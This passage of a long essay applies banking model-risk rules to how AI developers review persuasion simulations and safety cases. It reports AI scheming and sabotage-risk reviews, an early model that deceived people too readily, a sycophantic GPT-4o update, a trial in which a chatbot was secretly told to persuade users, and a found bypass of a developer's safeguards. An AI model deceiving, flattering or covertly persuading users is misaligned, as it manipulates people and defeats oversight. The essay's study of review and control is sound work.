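When an auditor finds an unlisted simulation in a developer's computing logs, someone has to work out whether the missing result matters and, if it does, delay the release. Bank supervisors call this kind of scrutiny effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a quantitative model changed. It was a guiding principle of the 2011 guidance. The April 2026 replacement keeps the term but sets a less demanding standard.

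### Incentives, competence and influence

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC wrote that effective challenge depends on incentives, competence and influence, and explained what each required of a bank.

A reviewer who gains from a favorable result tends to find one. The agencies therefore expected that the people validating a quantitative model would generally not have built it, use it or have a stake in whether it passed. They also suggested tying reviewers' pay and performance ratings to the quality of their reviews, including how critical and unbiased the reviews were. The builders could still do some of the checking, since they knew the calculations best, as long as an independent person examined that work and ran further tests.

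**Competence** meant technical skill and knowledge of the business that used the quantitative model. The reviewer of a social simulation would need to understand both the code and how persuasion experiments work, and few people know both. The reviewer could ask the builder for information but could not rely on the builder alone.

**Influence** meant that reviewers had explicit authority to challenge a quantitative model's builders and users and to take problems to more senior people. The reviewers' boss needed enough standing in the bank to get those problems fixed. If a review found significant deficiencies, the bank was not to use the model until it had fixed them, or was to use it only under very tight limits. If nobody could fix them, the bank was to reject the model.

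A bank can put all of this in a policy document and then ignore it. The agencies therefore suggested looking for a pattern of cases in which a review had changed a quantitative model or how the bank used it. An AI developer could easily keep a similar record. If its reviewers had examined 40 simulations and never changed one, either the simulations were very good or the reviewers had no power. Reviewers could also pad the record with trivial corrections, so each entry should state how much the correction changed the reported result.

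### Nobody complains about good news

The people who use a quantitative model also challenge it, sometimes fiercely. A manager who thinks a risk figure is too high will demand an explanation, and the model's builders may find a mistake. But the Federal Reserve and OCC warned that users are less likely to question a result that gives them an advantage. Users may even conclude that a model is reliable because its results look good for the bank.

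In the running example, this could bias the result even if everyone is honest. If someone mistakenly doubles the AI system's share of attention to 0.20, the shift comes out at 8.3 points and the product team starts looking for the mistake right away. If someone mistakenly halves it to 0.05, the shift comes out at 2.4 points and nobody looks. Even if both mistakes are equally common, the ones that go uncorrected make the AI system seem safer than it is.

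### Owners, control staff and auditors

The 2011 guidance divided the work among three groups. Each model had an **owner**, normally in the business unit that used it, who was accountable for its use and performance. The owner had to make sure the model was validated, report any changes promptly and give reviewers the information they needed.

**Control staff** set limits, managed the independent reviews and had the authority to restrict a quantitative model's use. They could let a bank use a model temporarily before its validation was complete, but only with safeguards such as a deadline for finishing the validation. **Internal auditors** checked that validation had taken place on time, that the reviewers were objective and skilled enough, and that they had enough standing to be heard. The auditors did not repeat the validation, and an auditor who had helped with one could not also assess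 the overall system. They reported to the board of directors, which was ultimately responsible.

At an AI developer, the owner would be the team that wants to cite the simulation in its safety case. The control staff would be a safety group with the power to forbid this, and the auditors would check whether the group uses that power. In a small company, one person may have to fill two of these roles, but no one should both build the simulation and decide whether it is good enough.

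### The London Whale

In January 2012, only nine months after its supervisors had issued their guidance, JPMorgan Chase had a separate group for reviewing quantitative models. The group still approved a faulty model that made a very risky portfolio look about half as risky.

The portfolio belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its London traders dealt in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies seem likely to default. One of them, Bruno Iksil, held positions so large that traders at other firms called him the London Whale.

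The bank measured the office's risk partly by value at risk, an estimate of the daily loss that the office should exceed on only 5 percent of trading days. In January the estimate rose well above the office's $95 million limit and put the whole bank over its own limit. Senior managers, including the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, temporarily raised the bank-wide limit. They expected the breach to end soon because the office was about to introduce a new value-at-risk model.

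The new model took effect at the end of January, and the office's reported risk fell from $132 million to $66 million. Meanwhile, the traders kept adding to their positions, and by the end of March the portfolio's face value had tripled to $157 billion.

The main accounts of what went wrong date from 2013. On 14 January, JPMorgan Chase agreed to consent orders with the Federal Reserve and the OCC that legally bound it to fix the problems, and that week it published a report by its own task force. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), written jointly by Democratic and Republican staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, followed in March.

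According to the bank's task force, the man who built the new model had never built a value-at-risk model before. He worked for the office whose risk he was measuring, and he had asked for more help but not received enough. Staff ran the calculation on a series of Excel spreadsheets, copying figures by hand from one to the next. Fortune (2013) reported that an overworked employee in London pasted in the wrong figures.

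One of the formulas was also wrong. It should have measured a rate's movement by dividing the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which is twice the average. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the change is 10 and the average is 105, so the movement is 9.5 percent. Dividing by the sum, 210, gives only 4.8 percent. The task force thought this mistake probably halved the measured volatility.

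The review group noticed the spreadsheets, described the manual process as error-prone, and asked the investment office to automate it. But the office was pressing for quick approval, and the group let it start using the model on the promise that the process would be automated, which never happened. The group also required only limited back-testing, a comparison of the model's forecasts with actual results. The task force concluded that the pressure may have made the reviewers more willing to overlook the problems they had seen.

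On 10 May the bank announced trading losses of about $2 billion and said it had gone back to the old model. The old model put the office's average value at risk for the first quarter at $129 million, up from the published $67 million. The losses eventually reached at least $6.2 billion.

The faulty model did not cause the whole loss. Even the corrected figure of $129 million was a tiny fraction of it, because value at risk estimates the loss on an ordinary bad day, not the loss when a position too large to sell collapses. Managers might also have ignored a correct figure, since the investment office breached its risk limits more than 330 times between January and April. But if the figure had been over the limit, they would at least have had to choose openly between cutting the positions and raising the limit again.

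Incentives, competence and influence all failed to some degree. Incentives were poor because the investment office wanted a lower figure, employed the model's builder and set the pace of the review. Competence was uneven, since the builder was inexperienced and the reviewers missed the faulty formula. Influence failed most clearly. The reviewers had found a serious weakness before the model went into use, and under the 2011 guidance banks should not use such a model, or should restrict it tightly. Senior managers saw the reported risk halve within days and accepted the lower figure.

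JPMorgan's internal investigation again raised the question of independence. Michael Cavanagh, who led the task force, had become co-head of the corporate and investment bank the previous summer. A critic in Fortune said that a company does a review this way when it doesn't "want to find anything unduly damaging". The magazine noted that much of the blame fell on junior staff and on executives who had already left. Still, the task force produced the most detailed account of the spreadsheet errors, and it was unflattering to the bank. The Senate investigators, who could demand emails and question supervisors, criticized the OCC for failing to follow up on bank reports that had shown the breached limits months before the losses became public.

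### What changed in 2026

In their 2026 guidance, the Federal Reserve and OCC still describe effective challenge as work for people with expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about change. But they now write that the quality of validation depends on how rigorous and effective the review is "rather than on organizational structure".

| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
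|---|---|---|
| Reviewers' pay | Tie it to the quality of their reviews | Not mentioned |
| Record of changes as a sign of influence | Suggested | Not mentioned |
| Warning that users rarely challenge favorable results | Included | Left out |
| Use before validation | When validation is not feasible, for example for lack of data | May also be necessary for "an urgent business need" |
| Significant deficiencies | No use, or very tight limits, until fixed | Validation clarifies whether corrective action may be warranted |
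| Regular review | At least once a year | Timing varies with the quantitative model |

There is a good case for putting less weight on organizational structure. JPMorgan had the right departments on its organization chart, but they did not help. In a small bank, a skeptical colleague on the same team may find more errors than a separate department that approves everything. The older guidance partly reflected this, since it also said to judge independence by actions and outcomes.

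An outsider can check structure, such as whether a reviewer reports to the head of trading, much more easily than rigor. To judge rigor, someone has to read the review and probably repeat part of it. The exception for urgent business needs is more worrying. The guidance asks for closer attention and suitable controls in such cases, but JPMorgan's investment office would surely have called its need urgent, and an AI developer with a launch date could claim urgency for nearly every release.

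### Reviewers inside AI companies

In the developer's inventory entry, the person responsible for validation works on the same team as the researcher who built the simulation. She may well be competent, but her incentives are poor because the release she might delay is her own team's project. Staff at AI companies also often own shares in their employer, so a delay could cost her money. The entry also gives her no authority to stop anyone from using the 4.5 points.

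OpenAI provided an example of weak influence in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and went along with their doubts and impulses. Like JPMorgan's reviewers, some of OpenAI's expert testers had noticed a problem, saying that the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to its favorable measurements, which included a trial with a small share of users, and released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update a few days later. In an account published that May, it admitted that the release had been the wrong decision and promised to let such concerns block future releases even when the measurements looked good.

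OpenAI's formal arrangements at the time also gave its reviewers less power than the 2011 banking guidance gave control staff. Under its April 2025 safety policy, an internal Safety Advisory Group examined the evidence and made recommendations, but the company's leaders decided whether to follow them. A board committee oversaw those decisions. Senior people at a bank can also overrule a reviewer, but they know an examiner may later ask them why.

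### Outside reviewers and what they could see

Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. This was an inability argument, like the one in the running example. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues examined the safety case from outside the company and published *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months.

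The reviewers relied on published documents. Google DeepMind clarified the main claim before they began and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy, to counter the tendency of people writing a safety case to look for evidence that supports it.

One of the case's main premises was that an AI system would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled humans to cause severe harm, because ordinary oversight stops everyone else. The reviewers looked for counterexamples and found two that involved no stealth. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Both were accidents, so they don't show that a scheming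 AI system could do the same, but they undermine the claim that ordinary oversight reliably prevents disasters.

Barrett and colleagues also found that the case lacked a definition of "severe harm". It left unclear whether the system under review included the tools and memory it might have in use, and whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees. They judged that the test results gave moderate support to the claim that the system did badly on these particular tests, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the dangerous abilities in real use. A reviewer of the developer's simulation could similarly distinguish what happened to the simulated voters from what would happen to real ones.

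The reviewers praised Google DeepMind for publishing an unusually explicit argument and considered most of its gaps typical of the field. But they had no influence over the release. Their review came out in April 2026, ten months after the system's model card, and they could not tell whether the company had used the safety case to decide on deployment or had written it purely as research.

Some other reviewers have had better access. In 2025 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4 system would sabotage the company's work. METR saw material that the public version left out. It agreed that the risk was very low but published its disagreements with parts of the argument. By then Opus 4 had been on the market for months. METR says that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although they give it free access to their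 systems. It needed approval from OpenAI's legal and communications staff to publish its report on GPT-5 that year.

Government AI institutes are publicly funded but rely largely on developers' goodwill for early access to models. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over a user's session, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Britain's AI Security Institute found a way around Anthropic's safeguards, and the company redesigned part of them in response.

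Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, gave the clearest warning against a release when it advised Anthropic not to deploy an early version of Claude Opus 4 because the model deceived people too readily. Anthropic released a later version in May 2025, after further training. Anthropic's staff had already found related faults in the early version, so the company might have held it back even without Apollo's advice.

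Outsiders' findings have therefore led to changes mostly where they could demonstrate a fault. An engineer who watches an attacker take over a session does not dispute that it is possible. The reviewer of an influence estimate has no such demonstration. She can point out that the developer assumed an attention share of 10 percent and that 20 percent is just as plausible, but the product team can reply that it prefers 10. Unless someone has decided in advance who settles such disagreements, the product team will probably prevail because it has a launch date to meet.

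### Can outsiders keep up?

Developers have a serious objection to outside review. Their own staff know the code, the data and the history of failed attempts, while an outsider may need weeks to learn these things. Bank supervisors recognized this problem, and in 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC told banks to weigh the benefits of outside reviewers against the extra time they need to understand internal systems. The agencies also wanted someone inside the bank who could understand the outsiders' results and make sure the bank acted on them.

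Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months for a single round of comments, and some of the team had never worked on a safety case before. They acknowledge that developers under commercial pressure will want something quicker. But much of the delay came from part-time work, and six people working full time could put in the same hours in about three weeks. The reviewers also spent effort reconstructing information that Google DeepMind may already have had, such as an analysis of how harm could occur. They write that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing material.

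In the running example, an outside reviewer's main handicap would be lack of access to usage data. Anyone can check the formula in an afternoon, but only the developer knows how much time people spend with its AI system and which topics they discuss, and this information matters more to the result than skill in running simulations. If the developer shares it, an outside reviewer can examine the method once, well before a release, and afterward look only at what has changed.

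AI systems could speed up the work further by reading code and repeating runs. But they would not be independent if the developer used copies of the same language model that plays the simulated voters.

*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), by Nagaraj and Lee, two Federal Reserve economists giving their own views, offers an argument against letting developers release first and outsiders review later at their own pace. It extends banks' methods for managing model risk to AI agents and proves that no amount of detection can substitute for prevention when the harm is irreversible. The proof assumes much of its conclusion, because it takes as given that a review cannot catch the irreversible act in time. That assumption is fairly realistic for a referendum, since the vote may take place before the review is finished.

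Reviewers with the powers of a bank's control staff could also impose a milder restriction than blocking a release, by letting the developer keep using its simulation to compare two versions of the AI system but not cite the 4.5 points in a safety case. The developer would then have to find other evidence or wait.

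## How quantitative models are tested against evidence

If a developer's reviewers won't let it cite the 4.5 points, it needs evidence that the figure is right. Banks faced the same demand for their quantitative models, and in 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC divided validation into three elements. Evaluating conceptual soundness means checking whether the theory, data and assumptions behind a quantitative model's design make sense. Ongoing monitoring checks that the model still works as intended once people rely on it. Outcomes analysis compares its results with what happened.

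A bank can check a model's design and monitor its calculations with documents and data it already has, but it can do outcomes analysis only after the modeled events have happened. For AI influence, outcomes analysis is by far the hardest part of testing.

### Checking the design

To assess a model's conceptual soundness, a reviewer reads the documentation and checks what evidence supports each choice. The 2011 guidance called for comparison with alternative theories and for data that represented the bank's own customers. City mortgage records, for example, are a poor basis for estimating defaults on farm loans.

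The developer's opinion formula does fairly well on theory, because researchers have tested it on groups of people. It does badly on data, since the developer only assumed that people's susceptibility is 0.5 and that the AI system gets 10 percent of their attention. The reviewer would then want to know how much these guesses matter. Sensitivity analysis answers that by changing an input and recalculating the result:

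| Susceptibility (s) | Shift in opinion | Compared with the 5-point limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.1 points | Under |
| 0.4 | 3.1 points | Under |
| 0.5 | 4.5 points | Under |
| 0.6 | 6.5 points | Over |
| 0.7 | 9.5 points | Over |
| 0.8 | 14.3 points | Over |

Raising susceptibility from 0.5 to 0.8 more than triples the shift and reverses the verdict. Part of the increase occurs in the first round, when opinion moves by 4 points instead of 2.5 because more susceptible people respond more to the AI system itself. The rest comes from people influencing one another. Each later round adds a fixed fraction, s(1 − a), of the previous round's change. The higher susceptibility raises this fraction from 0.45 to 0.72, which increases the total shift from 1.8 to 3.6 times the first round's change.

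The Federal Reserve and OCC regarded an unexpectedly large change in the output as a possible sign of an unstable model. They suggested that managers respond by modifying the model, relying on it less, limiting its use or developing a new approach. Such sensitivity doesn't necessarily mean the formula is wrong, since people who listen closely to one another may really be easy to sway. But the developer cannot responsibly report a single figure. If any susceptibility between 0.3 and 0.8 is plausible, the result is "between 2 and 14 points", and the safety case can't rely on such a wide range. The 2011 guidance recommended reporting ranges like this to avoid "spurious precision". The 2026 version no longer mentions sensitivity analysis, although it still suggests comparing alternative assumptions.

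### Monitoring and benchmarks

Monitoring starts with routine checks that catch many errors. The bank confirms that the input data are still accurate and complete, and that nobody can change the code without approval and a record of the change. In 2011 the agencies warned that spreadsheets built by users were especially risky, and JPMorgan soon had problems with spreadsheets of this kind.

They also told banks to track overrides, cases where staff ignore or change a model's result based on their own judgment. Frequent overrides suggest that the model needs revision, especially if the staff are usually right. In the running example, the developer's team might routinely cut the simulated shift by a third because it considers the simulated people too gullible. A record of the team's overrides would show whether it ever adjusts a result upward.

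Benchmarking compares a quantitative model with an alternative one. A large difference needs an explanation but doesn't prove the model is wrong, because the error may be in the benchmark. Close agreement is evidence for the model, though the agencies warned that it could give a bank a false degree of comfort.

A population played by language models needs extra monitoring, because the same question can produce a different answer each time. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, adapt banks' methods for this purpose. Garcia-Lorite works at the Spanish bank BBVA and Merino at an insurer. They give a language model the same prompt many times, starting afresh each time, and record how often each answer occurs. Then they change the wording or add information and repeat the process. They measure the distance between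 the two sets of answers by adding up the differences in frequency and halving the total. If a simulated voter supports rent control in 60 percent of runs with one wording and 50 percent with another, the distance is 0.1. The distance ranges from 0, when the frequencies are identical, to 1, when the two sets have no answer in common.

A developer could run this test whenever the owner of the language model updates it. The test doesn't require access to the language model's internals, but its sample may miss rare answers. It also measures only whether the simulated voters have changed, and stable simulated voters could still respond to persuasion quite differently from real people.

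### Counting a bank's bad days

Back-testing, which compares forecasts with actual results, is banks' most developed form of outcomes analysis. A bank must use results that it did not use to build the model, and each forecast must cover the same length of time as the result, so the bank checks a one-day forecast against one day's profit or loss.

The best-known example concerns value at risk. If a bank's 99 percent value at risk is $10 million, the bank should lose more than that on only one trading day in a hundred. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. An accurate model should produce 2.5 exceptions on average over 250 trading days, which is about a year.

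The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, turned this into a rule. Under the Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996), a bank multiplied its value at risk by 3 to get its capital requirement for market risk, and by more if it had too many exceptions. The probability of exactly k exceptions follows from the binomial formula, where p is the true chance of an exception on any one day:

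`P(k) = [250! / (k!(250−k)!)] · p^k · (1−p)^(250−k)`

The Committee used these probabilities to set three zones. The last three columns show how often a quantitative model lands in each zone if its value at risk really covers 99, 98 or 97 percent of days:

| Zone | Exceptions | Multiplier | 99% (accurate) | 98% | 97% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 3.4 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% |
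| Red | 10 or more | 4 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% |

An accurate quantitative model gets five or more exceptions about 11 percent of the time by chance. One that covers only 98 percent of days stays in the green zone about 44 percent of the time. Lowering the threshold would catch more bad models but also penalize more good ones. No single threshold avoids both errors, so the Committee chose three zones.

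Coverage of 98 percent instead of 99 percent means twice as many exceptions. If daily results follow a bell curve, the bank's value at risk would have to be about 14 percent higher to reach the 99 percent standard. The Committee derived the first penalty from this figure, since 3 times 1.14 is about 3.4.

In the yellow zone, the burden is on the bank to prove that its model is sound. The bank can argue that it was unlucky or that markets moved unusually. If it finds that a computer error misstated an office's positions, the penalty should apply. In the red zone, the penalty is almost automatic. The Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, the version in force since 2023, keeps the same boundaries but calls the yellow zone amber. It also tests each trading desk separately, and a desk with more than 12 exceptions in a year can no longer use the bank's internal model.

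### Exceptions in March 2020

When the pandemic reached financial markets, many banks' quantitative models failed at the same time. In the Federal Reserve note *Banks' Backtesting Exceptions during the COVID-19 Crash*, Abboud, Anderson and colleagues (2021) studied nine of the most important US banks, which averaged 6.3 exceptions each in the first three months of 2020. That many exceptions would put a bank in the yellow zone even if it had no more that year.

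The resulting penalties would have raised banks' capital requirements by $3.3 billion in the middle of a crisis, but regulators prevented this. According to the OCC's *Bulletin 2020-47* (2020), they let certain banks keep their multiplier from the end of 2019. They later disregarded every exception between 6 and 27 March.

To test whether the banks' calculations were at fault, Abboud and colleagues applied six versions of standard methods to a simple portfolio of shares, government bonds and corporate bonds. Those versions produced between 6 and 11 exceptions. The banks had done about as well as the best of them on much more complicated portfolios, so they were not unusually careless. The results are less reassuring about value at risk itself, because every version of the method failed in the crash, when capital is most useful.

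The Basel probabilities also assume that exceptions are independent from one day to the next, which did not hold. *Evaluating Banks' Value-at-Risk Models during the COVID-19 Crisis* (2023), a study of individual trading desks, found that exceptions over the previous ten business days helped predict new ones. Six exceptions in one month may therefore be closer to one failure than to six separate ones.

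The Basel Committee anticipated such a cluster in 1996 and allowed supervisors to be lenient, but only "under the most extraordinary circumstances". March 2020 probably qualified. An AI developer whose forecast failed during a heated election could also claim extraordinary circumstances, so it would help to agree in advance on who decides what counts as extraordinary.

### Why stress tests cannot get such a score

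Even this imperfect test relies on 250 results a year. The Federal Reserve based its scenarios on four severe recessions in half a century, and at that rate it would take about 3,000 years to collect 250 results. Nor will any recession match the published scenario. If unemployment peaks at 8 percent instead of 10 and house prices rise, nobody can tell from a bank's actual losses whether the projection for the scenario was right.

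In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC suggested a partial solution for quantitative models with long forecast horizons. They advised banks to look for early warning signs soon after introducing such a model and to evaluate it over shorter periods, while still back-testing it over the full period when possible. A supervisor can also test a stress test's loan-loss projections separately, by replacing the hypothetical unemployment rate with the actual one and comparing the projected losses with the real ones.

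The pandemic seemed to offer an unusually good opportunity to test the models against evidence. Unemployment averaged 3.8 percent in the first quarter of 2020 and 13.1 percent in the second. Some critics had called the Fed's scenarios unrealistic, but Governor Lael Brainard replied that the shock to unemployment and output "far exceeded" that year's scenario, according to Mondaq's *FRB Reports 2020 Supervisory Stress Test Results*.

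The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Stress Test Results under the Severely Adverse Scenario* for 2020 projected $433 billion of loan losses at 33 banks over nine quarters. Because the economy was already doing worse than this scenario in some ways, the Fed also modeled three paths for the pandemic. The ABA Banking Journal reported that the banks' combined capital ratio would fall to 9.5 percent with a quick recovery, 8.1 percent with a slow one and 7.7 percent with a second wave of infections. These calculations left out government support. The Federal Reserve reported an actual ratio of 12.2 percent in the second quarter.

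Feldman and Schmidt (2021), in *Government fiscal support protected banks from huge losses during the COVID-19 crisis*, worked out what a simple loss formula would have predicted. They work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and they fitted the formula to data from 1985 to early 2020:

`loss rate = 0.07 + 0.93 × last quarter's loss rate + 0.29 × change in unemployment`

The loss rate, an annualized percentage of all loans, was 0.53 percent in the first quarter of 2020. Unemployment then rose by 9.3 percentage points, so the formula gives a loss rate of about 3.3 percent for the second quarter, or $88 billion in three months. Banks lost $15 billion in that quarter. For the last three quarters of 2020, the formula gives losses of almost $170 billion, compared with actual losses of $38 billion.

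Feldman and Schmidt attribute most of the $130 billion difference to government payments to households and firms, which let borrowers keep up with their loans. They therefore do not conclude that the formula is bad, although this is a terrible result by the standards of back-testing. Their explanation has some support. In the first half of 2020, banks set aside about half a percent of their loans each quarter, a rate that would have meant losses of about $158 billion over the same nine months. The Federal Reserve had also warned in its *Assessment of Bank Capital during the Recent Coronavirus Event* (2020) that government action could disturb the usual link between the economy and credit losses.

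The difference between predicted and actual loan losses measures the effect of the government's help only if the formula would have been right without it. A back-test is supposed to test that assumption, but a single episode cannot separate an error in the formula from the effect of the rescue. The pandemic showed that a scenario with 10 percent unemployment was not absurdly harsh and that the usual relationship between unemployment and loan losses does not always hold, but it left open whether banks had enough capital to get through such a recession without help.

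An AI developer would have the same difficulty testing a simulation against a real referendum. If opinion moved less than the simulation predicted, the simulation might be wrong, or newspapers might have reported the chatbot's bias and made people wary.

### Trials with people

A randomized trial deals with this problem by creating a comparison group. Researchers give some people a persuasive chatbot and others an ordinary one, and outside events affect both groups alike. Two large studies published in 2026 show what such trials can contribute.

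Velez and Nikolovski, working with Joshua Kalla of Yale, built their own chatbot service and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants spent four weeks getting used to the service. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for eight weeks and paid them to have at least ten conversations a week about whatever they liked. For one group, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

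Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted support for a $1,500 monthly payment by about 1 percentage point in the intended direction (uncertainty range −1.6 to 3.7). The one open conversation shifted it by 21 points. On the more sensitive measure, which combined three questions, covert persuasion had a small, barely statistically significant effect.

Basic income came up in only 3.4 percent of the covert group's conversations, and 40 percent of its members never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added economic news and conversation starters to the service. This rarity explains only part of the difference, because the researchers estimate that even among people whom a covert argument reached, the effect was about a fifth as large as that of the open conversation. Participants whose usual topics gave the chatbot more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those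 with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded. One possible reason is that the covert arguments were brief, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. Even so, the covert group was slightly more likely than the group with the unmodified chatbot to say that the chatbot was biased, and slightly less willing to keep using it.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how much text conversations changed people's views. In four experiments, 6,923 people took part in almost 19,000 conversations with AI systems or human persuaders, mostly about British policy issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. In the first two experiments, compared with a chat about a neutral topic, AI systems shifted ratings by about 14 points and elite debaters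 by 8. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a big international tournament, and they chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

The advantage seems to come from how much the AI systems write. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against AI. A developer could therefore change its product's influence considerably by allowing longer answers, and a trial of the old version would no longer apply.

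Hackenburg and colleagues also tested behavior by letting participants give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. A conversation with an AI system raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. But among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on giving.

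The two studies' estimates of the strength of an open argument are surprisingly close. In the American trial, the open conversation moved people by 0.49 points on a scale from 1 to 5, or about 12 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The studies leave unclear how often such conversations take place when nobody is paying for them. Velez and Nikolovski cite an Anthropic analysis in which 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections, were about elections or voting.

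### What a trial can check

A developer can test whether its simulated people respond to persuasion as real people do by repeating the American experiment on them, with the same instructions and questions, and checking whether covert persuasion again has a small effect and an open argument a large one. The experiment's results appeared on 25 November 2026, so they cannot be in the training data of a language model whose training ended earlier.

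One match would not prove much. To come closer to a Basel test, the developer could choose 20 topics, publish a range for each that it expects to contain the real effect nine times out of ten, and then run the trials. An accurate simulation would miss twice on average, and the chance of five or more misses would be only about 4 percent. But if the ranges contained the real effect only three times out of four, there would still be a 41 percent chance of four misses or fewer. Twenty trials with thousands of participants each would cost a great deal and leave almost as much doubt about the simulation as a year of trading leaves about a bank's model.

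These trials measure the effect on the person who talks to the chatbot. Participants' friends and relatives mostly were not in the study, so hardly anyone around them had changed. In the opinion formula, this corresponds to holding everyone else's opinion fixed, and a person's own shift is then:

`individual effect = s·a·(1−x0)`

If the whole population uses the AI system, people also influence one another, and the total shift is the individual effect divided by 1 − s(1−a). Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.05 points on the five-point scale, which is 1.25 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Taking that as the individual effect, with an average starting opinion of 0.50, the formula gives:

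| Susceptibility (s) | Attention share (a) that fits the trial | Shift in the whole population |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5.0% | 2.4 points |
| 0.8 | 3.1% | 5.6 points |
| 0.9 | 2.8% | 10.0 points |

All three rows fit the trial equally well, but only the first is under the developer's limit. The trial measures the product of susceptibility and attention, while the spread from person to person depends on susceptibility separately. The developer's original assumptions imply an individual effect of 2.5 points, about the highest the trial's uncertainty range allows. The trial is therefore good news about the direct effect of covert persuasion, at least on basic income, but it does not show how far the effect would spread.

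Researchers can measure some of the spread by also surveying people who didn't use the chatbot. The political scientist David Nickerson did something similar in 2002, when canvassers urged one person in each two-person household to vote. About 60 percent of the effect on the person who answered the door passed to the other. A developer could offer its AI system to one member of each household and survey the others, although household members probably influence each other more than colleagues or online acquaintances do.

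The effects of years of exposure are even harder to measure. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the covert effect over the eight weeks, and the British follow-up suggests that the effect of a single conversation mostly wears off. Neither result shows what happens to someone who talks to the same chatbot every day for five years. The influence might build up, or it might level off once the person has heard every argument. A five-year trial would end years after the AI system it tested had become obsolete.

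### When the outcomes are missing

Banks sometimes had to use a quantitative model that they could not test properly, for instance because a product was too new to have any history. The Federal Reserve and OCC allowed this in their 2011 guidance, but they expected the bank to record the gap and tell the people who used the results, including senior management. The bank also had to compensate for the uncertainty with other controls and pay more attention to the model's limitations when deciding whether to use it.

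The developer would disclose, next to the 4.5-point figure, that nobody has measured how far the AI system's influence spreads between people or what it does over years. A limit on use might restrict the simulation to topics the developer has also tested in a trial. Other controls could include a cap on usage and regular public surveys after release, though surveys will miss small shifts.

The rule is weak because disclosure takes little effort and a warning soon becomes a standard paragraph that nobody reads. The Basel Committee is stricter about missing data in back-testing. Any day for which a bank cannot calculate its profit or its value at risk generally counts as an exception. A similar rule for AI developers would treat the AI system as exceeding the limit on every topic without a trial. That would be harsh, but it would give developers a strong reason to run trials.

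### Assumptions that only look harsh

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC warned banks that an assumption that looks conservative may not be. They allowed cautious adjustments, but told banks to be careful about relying on conservatism to defend a model, as banks had done. A developer without outcome data may make the same argument, claiming that its assumptions are so pessimistic that the true shift must be smaller than its estimate. But taking an extreme value from a range doesn't help if the range itself is wrong. If the developer believes that susceptibility lies between 0.4 and 0.6, its worst case is 0.6, which gives a shift of 6.5 points. If the true value is 0.8, the real shift is more than twice that.

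The developer's most pessimistic-looking assumption, that the AI system always argues for the extreme position, is the worst case only under some theories of how opinions change. It produces the largest shift in the opinion formula. But some researchers assume that people ignore views too far from their own. If everyone starts at 0.50 and ignores opinions more than 0.3 away, an AI system that argues for 1 has no effect, the mildest possible result, while one that argues for 0.70 moves opinion by 1.8 points.

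The persuasion trials give this theory little support, since people changed their views substantially when a chatbot openly argued against them. An openly one-sided chatbot might still do less damage than a subtle one, because users would notice and switch to another product. That would reduce the attention share, which the formula holds constant.

An assumption can also stop being conservative as conditions change. An attention share of 10 percent may be generous for a new chatbot and far too low two years later. The Federal Reserve and OCC therefore wanted banks that called their results conservative to define the term and measure how conservative the results were. They also warned against too much conservatism, because people stop taking the results seriously. If the developer's simulation predicts a shift of 30 points for every product, its managers will soon learn to ignore it, even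 when it is right.

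## What happened when banks' own models set their capital

The developer in the running example judges its own product, much as a bank does when it uses an internal model to calculate its capital requirement. Economists have studied how banks have used this freedom.

### What supervisors hoped to gain

The first international capital agreement, Basel I, put assets into a few classes with fixed risk weights. Corporate loans generally had a weight of 100 percent, and banks needed capital equal to 8 percent of risk-weighted assets. Some long-term debt counted as capital. A bank therefore needed €8 of capital for every €100 it lent to a company, however risky the company was. Riskier companies pay higher interest, so the rule made lending to them more attractive.

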